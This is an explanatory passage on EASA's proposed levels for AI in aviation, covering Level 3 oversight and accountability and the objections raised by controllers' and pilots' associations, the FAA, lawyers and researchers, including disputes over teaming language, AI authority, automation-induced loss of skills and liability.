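Level 3 is further from formal rules than Levels 1 and 2 because the rulemaking task builds on Issue 02, and it is Proposed Issue 03 that adds Level 3. EASA describes Proposed Issue 03 as a means of "exploration" for the aviation community.

EASA had already outlined in Issue 02 how the human-factors work would change. At 3A, one person might supervise several aircraft without watching any of them continuously. EASA expected that this person's job would have to be redesigned and that they would need enough explanation to override a decision when necessary. At 3B there is no end user, so nobody needs an explanation during the operation, but engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators still need to know how the system works.

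Human oversight is harder to arrange. Article 14 of the AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, but EASA defines Level 3B by the absence of an end user. At its 2025 conference, the agency held a panel on human oversight at Level 3, with participants from Boeing, Airbus and Rolls-Royce. A year later, it told other aviation authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and that the human needs a workable role, with training, alerts and a way to override the system.

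Accountability is also unsettled. In Issue 02, EASA left it to later guidance, and in September 2026 the agency was still suggesting that authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision "in the case of advanced automation". The recording requirements would help establish what a system did, but EASA intends the crash-protected data for official safety investigations, which aim to prevent future accidents and do not assign responsibility.

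The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* attributes to the draft both oversight by an independent monitoring system and a "net safety benefit" credit, which would lower the assurance level required of AI that makes operations safer overall. EASA's public summaries do not confirm either proposal. EASA did write in September 2026 that some AI applications bring a demonstrable safety benefit. In the same paper, it insisted that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but it did not say whether a benefit in one area could offset weaker assurance in another.

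## What objections have been raised to the levels?

Pilots, air traffic controllers, lawyers and researchers have criticised sorting automation or AI into levels. Some discuss EASA's scheme directly. Others object to automation scales in general, or to describing software as a colleague, and their arguments apply only partly to EASA's levels.

### One scale for shared work

In *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues found the classification ambiguous, particularly for decision support and for functions that detect or predict something. The finding comes from HUCAN, a research project on certifying highly automated systems within SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management. The project applied EASA's levels and a SESAR scale to four use cases, all concerned with using airspace and capacity more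 flexibly.

Many such functions fall at Levels 1A and 1B, which companies are likely to reach first. The paper does not separate the results by scale, so some of the ambiguity may come from SESAR's scale. But EASA's own examples show a similar difficulty, since EASA puts one trajectory prediction at Level 1A and another at Level 1B.

Lanzi and colleagues still want the level to be central to certification, because they think a regulator's demands should match what a system does and the risk it brings. They also argue that authorities should certify a system for each specific use, which may differ between locations. EASA's method partly allows for this, because the level depends on the tasks in the concept of operations. The same software could therefore get different levels in two control centres that use it differently.

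In its 2024 guidance, *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems*, the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) recommends against using automation levels and taxonomies at all. IFATCA argues that they treat the human and the machine as separate parts and measure how much work has passed from one to the other. In a control room the two depend on each other, so taking away one task changes the rest of the job. If software handles the routine traffic, the controller is left with the situations the designers could not automate. These tend to be rare, complicated and urgent, and the controller now has less practice.

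IFATCA cites SESAR's Levels of Automation Taxonomy as an example. The scale ends with full automation of a sequence of actions, and IFATCA interprets its goal as removing the human operator. That description fits EASA's levels less well. They also end with the human absent, but Level 2B, where the human and the AI can redivide the work, is close to the joint system IFATCA wants.

IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) repeats the federation's position that controllers' responsibility should fall in proportion to "the level of automation" and their ability to intervene. IFATCA would find that policy hard to apply without some kind of scale to tell one level from another.

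EASA's levels leave out relationships in which the system directs the human. *Collaboration with Automation* (Drogoul and Palanque, 2024) includes them in GUSPATO, a scale of seven relationships between a human and a system. The letters stand for the human's role, which runs from god through user, supervisor, partner, assistant and tool to object, while the system's role runs the other way. In the first relationship, the human creates the system. In the third, the human delegates tasks to an assistant and monitors it, and in the fourth, the two share authority and responsibility equally. From the fifth on, the roles reverse, and the system gives the human tasks and monitors how well the human does them.

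At EASA's final level the human is absent, whereas at GUSPATO's the human is still present but no longer in charge. EASA has no class for a system that directs a person, although some of its 2B objectives suggest one, such as detecting the user's poor decisions. If a busy pilot followed nearly every suggestion from Proxima, EASA's imaginary co-pilot, Proxima would still be classed as 2B because the pilot could overrule it.

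Drogoul and Palanque cite EASA's Roadmap with approval and did not intend GUSPATO as an attack on the agency's levels. They take the Roadmap as evidence that regulators will allow only GUSPATO's first three rows in the coming years, which would put an equal partnership some way off. EASA's Level 2B is not quite equal either, since the end user can intervene in every decision.

### Software as a teammate

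The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises against describing AI in human terms. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* includes the principle "Treat AI as an algorithm or computer, not as a human". According to the FAA, AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a co-pilot or take part in crew resource management, the methods crews use to work together.

The FAA gives two reasons. First, describing automation in human terms blurs responsibility. When automation takes over a person's task, responsibility moves to the system's designer, but calling the system a teammate can suggest that the software itself is answerable. Second, pilots need to know how their automation behaves when it goes wrong. A pilot who thinks of it as a colleague may expect it to fail as a colleague would, by getting tired or misunderstanding an instruction, but a learned system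 can fail in ways no human would.

The FAA wants pilots to understand that AI is not "another human with whom they can reason or negotiate", but under EASA's Level 2B objectives, a system should be able to do both. Changing the vocabulary would not resolve this conflict, because a company could drop the words "virtual co-pilot" from its application and still have a product built to negotiate.

The FAA presented its advice as general principles, not as a criticism of EASA. It accepts that AI may have some control authority over particular flight functions, so its advice does not rule out a system that acts automatically. The FAA bases its argument on experience with complex automation and cites no experiment in which wording changed how pilots behaved. AI systems have become much better at conversation since 2024, which weakens the claim that nobody can reason with them. But their fluency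 may also make the FAA's second worry more serious, because it gives pilots more reason to expect human judgement from them.

In *Flying High for AI?*, Emanuilov and Dheu (2021), two lawyers at the University of Leuven, raised an earlier objection to EASA's definition of AI in Roadmap 1.0, which described systems as "coming to [their] own conclusions" and holding natural dialogues with people. They thought this wording could confuse the aviation community about the purpose of AI, which they took to be supporting decisions.

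EASA has since become more careful, for instance by narrowing its use of "teaming". It has also written an ethics objective. According to its slide presentation *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, applicants should ensure that a Level 2 system carries no risk of creating attachment or manipulating the end user's behaviour. This addresses some effects of a human-like system, but not the FAA's concern that pilots will misjudge how it fails.

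Pham, Ali and colleagues (2024), at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, criticise teaming from the opposite side. They think the term suggests that people and AI have separate roles, and they prefer a "hybrid" of the two. Their argument is about teaming in general, but EASA's scheme does assign each task to either the person or the AI at any one time, even at Level 2B. This is an advantage for certification, because an investigator can establish who was supposed to be doing what.

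Even the critics use the language of partnership. IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group (JCHMS WG)* (2026) describes AI tools as "powerful but fallible partners".

### Whether AI should have any authority

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots in Europe, has a more basic objection. EASA's levels rank AI applications by how much operational authority they have, and the ECA told Halldale in response to NPA 2025-07 that humans must remain the sole decision-makers. It warned against rules that people could read as "granting operational authority, even limited, to AI systems" where safety is critical.

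*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a December 2025 joint position paper by ECA and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), allows AI to present options but "never a fixed outcome". Under its proposals, the pilot would choose which option to take, if any, and start the action, and the system would show how it arrived at the options and its confidence level for them.

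Under these conditions, most Level 1 systems would be acceptable. A radio tool that tunes itself after the pilot accepts a frequency might also be acceptable, because the pilot starts the action. EASA's automatic landing system, at Level 2A, would not be, because it makes the decision itself. IFATCA's policy similarly limits AI to decision support for controllers.

The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA want AI to do no more than offer options, but they also want regulators to hold it to the same standard as any other aircraft system. These demands are in some tension because conventional automation already does more than offer options. Autoland, for example, is a standard feature of airliners. The demands are compatible only if learned software differs from conventional automation in a way that matters. The associations argue that it does, because nobody can trace how a "black box" reaches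 its output. That argument for a special limit on AI weakens if explanations and testing improve enough. Pilots also have a stake in the outcome, since EASA's example of a 2B system is for an aircraft with a reduced crew.

EASA told Halldale that authority remains the basis of the classification in NPA 2025-07 and that possible harm is an additional criterion, as it is for conventional systems. It also said that the draft deliberately restricts how critical an AI system may be, at least initially, and does not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service. This suggests that the ceilings in Issue 02 survive in some form. They would keep AI out of the most critical functions for now, which addresses part of the pilots' concern, but a less critical system could still make decisions.

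### Oversight on paper

At Levels 1 and 2, EASA relies on an end user who can check the system and step in. That user may still fail to do so because of inattention, lack of time or lack of practice.

IFATCA expects controllers to lose skills where tools take over understanding traffic or managing conflicts between aircraft. Its 2024 guidance draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in the 1980s that the human contribution becomes more important as a control system becomes more advanced. Operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, because they rarely have to intervene. IFATCA proposes keeping controllers active in the main tasks, with clear fallback procedures and training for when the tool fails.

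Some mistakes are also hard to notice, even for an attentive person. Drogoul and Palanque give the example of a vision system that looks for debris on runways. It found 1,566 objects, raised 134 false alarms and missed 215 objects, or about one in eight. A person can reject a false alarm by looking at the image, but nothing prompts them to look for an object that the system missed. If the tool only displays what it finds, it would probably be Level 1A, which gives the end user full authority, but that authority would do little to help them catch the missed objects.

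Training managers have raised a similar concern about skills. Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response* reports on a meeting where they warned of "cognitive erosion", in which people who rely on AI lose the ability to think critically without it. They were mainly discussing AI that helps instructors assess trainees. The same could happen to pilots or controllers, but the meeting produced recommendations and no measurements of the effect.

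*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports on an EASA survey that asked aviation professionals to rate their comfort, trust and acceptance in eight hypothetical scenarios. These included support for pilots in a go-around, speech recognition, the risk of losing skills and teaming with an AI system. Two thirds of respondents did not accept at least one scenario. Across all the scenarios, respondents tended not to have a clear or certain opinion, but they strongly favoured regulation.

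The two-thirds figure includes respondents who rejected one scenario and accepted the other seven, so it does not by itself show broad opposition. Several scenarios, such as assigning airlines to terminals or monitoring people's physiological data, also have little to do with authority in flight. The reasons for rejecting a scenario are more relevant here, and they include doubts about the systems' performance, concerns about accountability, and the need for human oversight and control. The survey shows that these concerns are common among professionals, but it does not measure how often people miss an AI system's mistakes.

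EASA's objectives on over-reliance and the loss of skills show that it accepts much of this objection. Berlenga writes that the agency will use the survey's findings in Issue 03 and in the rulemaking.

The classification does not account for how often end users catch a system's errors, because it depends on what they are able to do. Two systems could both be Level 2A even if pilots catch nearly every error in one and only half in the other. An applicant could measure the difference in a simulator by introducing wrong outputs and counting how many the pilots correct. The result would not change the level under EASA's definitions, but it would show how much protection the end user's authority gives in practice.

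### Who is liable

Soon after the levels first appeared, the lawyers Emanuilov and Dheu argued that as control moves from people to machines, it becomes harder to say whose fault an accident was. Many liability rules depend on showing that a person or company acted wrongly, but an AI system's behaviour may result from choices by its developer, its data suppliers, the operator and the regulator that approved it. They acknowledged that liability law lies outside EASA's remit but wanted the Roadmap to discuss it.

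The AI level has little to do with an airline's liability to passengers. Emanuilov and Dheu expected airlines to remain liable under the existing international and European rules, which do not require a passenger to prove who made the mistake. The level matters more afterwards, when the airline, the manufacturer and the crew dispute who was responsible.

Level 2B is the most awkward case because the end user has only partial authority, yet EASA holds that end users remain accountable throughout Level 2, as they are today. In its 2025 paper, IFATCA argues that controllers should be free not to use an AI tool until liability is settled. A year later, it added that controllers cannot reasonably be fully accountable for errors in opaque automation that they had no power to influence. It wants to divide responsibility among designers, manufacturers, regulators and operators according to their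 actual control and knowledge. The FAA's view is similar in one respect, since it holds that responsibility passes to the designer when automation takes over a human's work.

ECA and IFALPA worry that unclear liability could also affect decisions during a flight. Suppose a pilot rejects a virtual co-pilot's warning that their plan is poor, and the system records the exchange. If the flight ends badly, there is a record of the pilot ignoring good advice. Accepting bad advice might be easier to defend. A pilot who knows this has a reason to follow the system against their own judgement, which would undermine the oversight that Level 2 depends on.

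A fixed level does not show who was in control at a given moment. Lanzi and colleagues found liability a particular concern for systems that switch between full automation and working with a person. EASA would classify such a system by its full capability, perhaps at Level 3, but an accident could happen while a person was handling most of the tasks. Investigators would then need a record of how tasks were divided at the time.

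Later texts have not resolved the problem of liability. In *The future of Air Traffic Management*, Baumgartner says it may be the "biggest elephant in the room" in his field. He coordinates IFATCA's work with SESAR, and two of the federation's representatives sat on the group whose work led to NPA 2025-07. He says the NPA offers a first approach to the issue. But according to Halldale, responsibility under the proposal "remains with the end user at all times". If that is right, EASA has kept its earlier position rather than adopting the sliding scale that IFATCA wants.

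### Several scales side by side

Air traffic managers had a way of describing automation before EASA introduced its AI levels. SESAR proposed combining EASA's levels with its own taxonomy when it prepared the latest European ATM Master Plan, the long-term plan for modernising air traffic management. Lanzi and colleagues describe the result as six levels, from low automation to full autonomy without human supervision.

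EASA's Issue 02 has six classes and SESAR's scale has six levels, but they do not match one to one, because SESAR's levels describe how much of the work is automated, regardless of the technology. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* notes that simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI. Such a system would rank high on SESAR's scale but have no EASA level. A highly automated system could also contain a small neural network that only improves a prediction, as in EASA's climb-rate example, which is 1A.

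A broader question is whether AI needs its own scale. Lanzi and colleagues argue that regulators should look at the functions a system performs, whatever technique its developers used. The FAA wants to treat problems between people and automation as ordinary human-factors problems unless AI adds a risk that other automation lacks. Emanuilov and Dheu pointed out that aviation had more than eighty years of experience in standardising automation, and that new AI standards would have to be reconciled with it.

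EASA's best defence is that AI can add such risks. Conventional automation does not usually argue for a different plan in ordinary language, and its designers can trace its behaviour to written requirements. EASA relies on existing human-factors guidance at Level 1A, much as the FAA would. The objectives it adds at higher levels are easiest to justify at 2B, where the system can negotiate. The case is weaker at 2A, because a conventional autopilot also makes automatic changes that a pilot must monitor and may need to override.

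Differences between regulators could be a bigger problem for manufacturers than differences between scales. The FAA plans to start with less critical uses and suggests that functions whose failure would have only minor effects may be suitable. EASA's initial limit for supervised learning on aircraft is one step higher. A company that wants approval from both would therefore have to meet the stricter limit, and it might have to describe the same Level 2B product as a collaborator to EASA and as a tool to the FAA.
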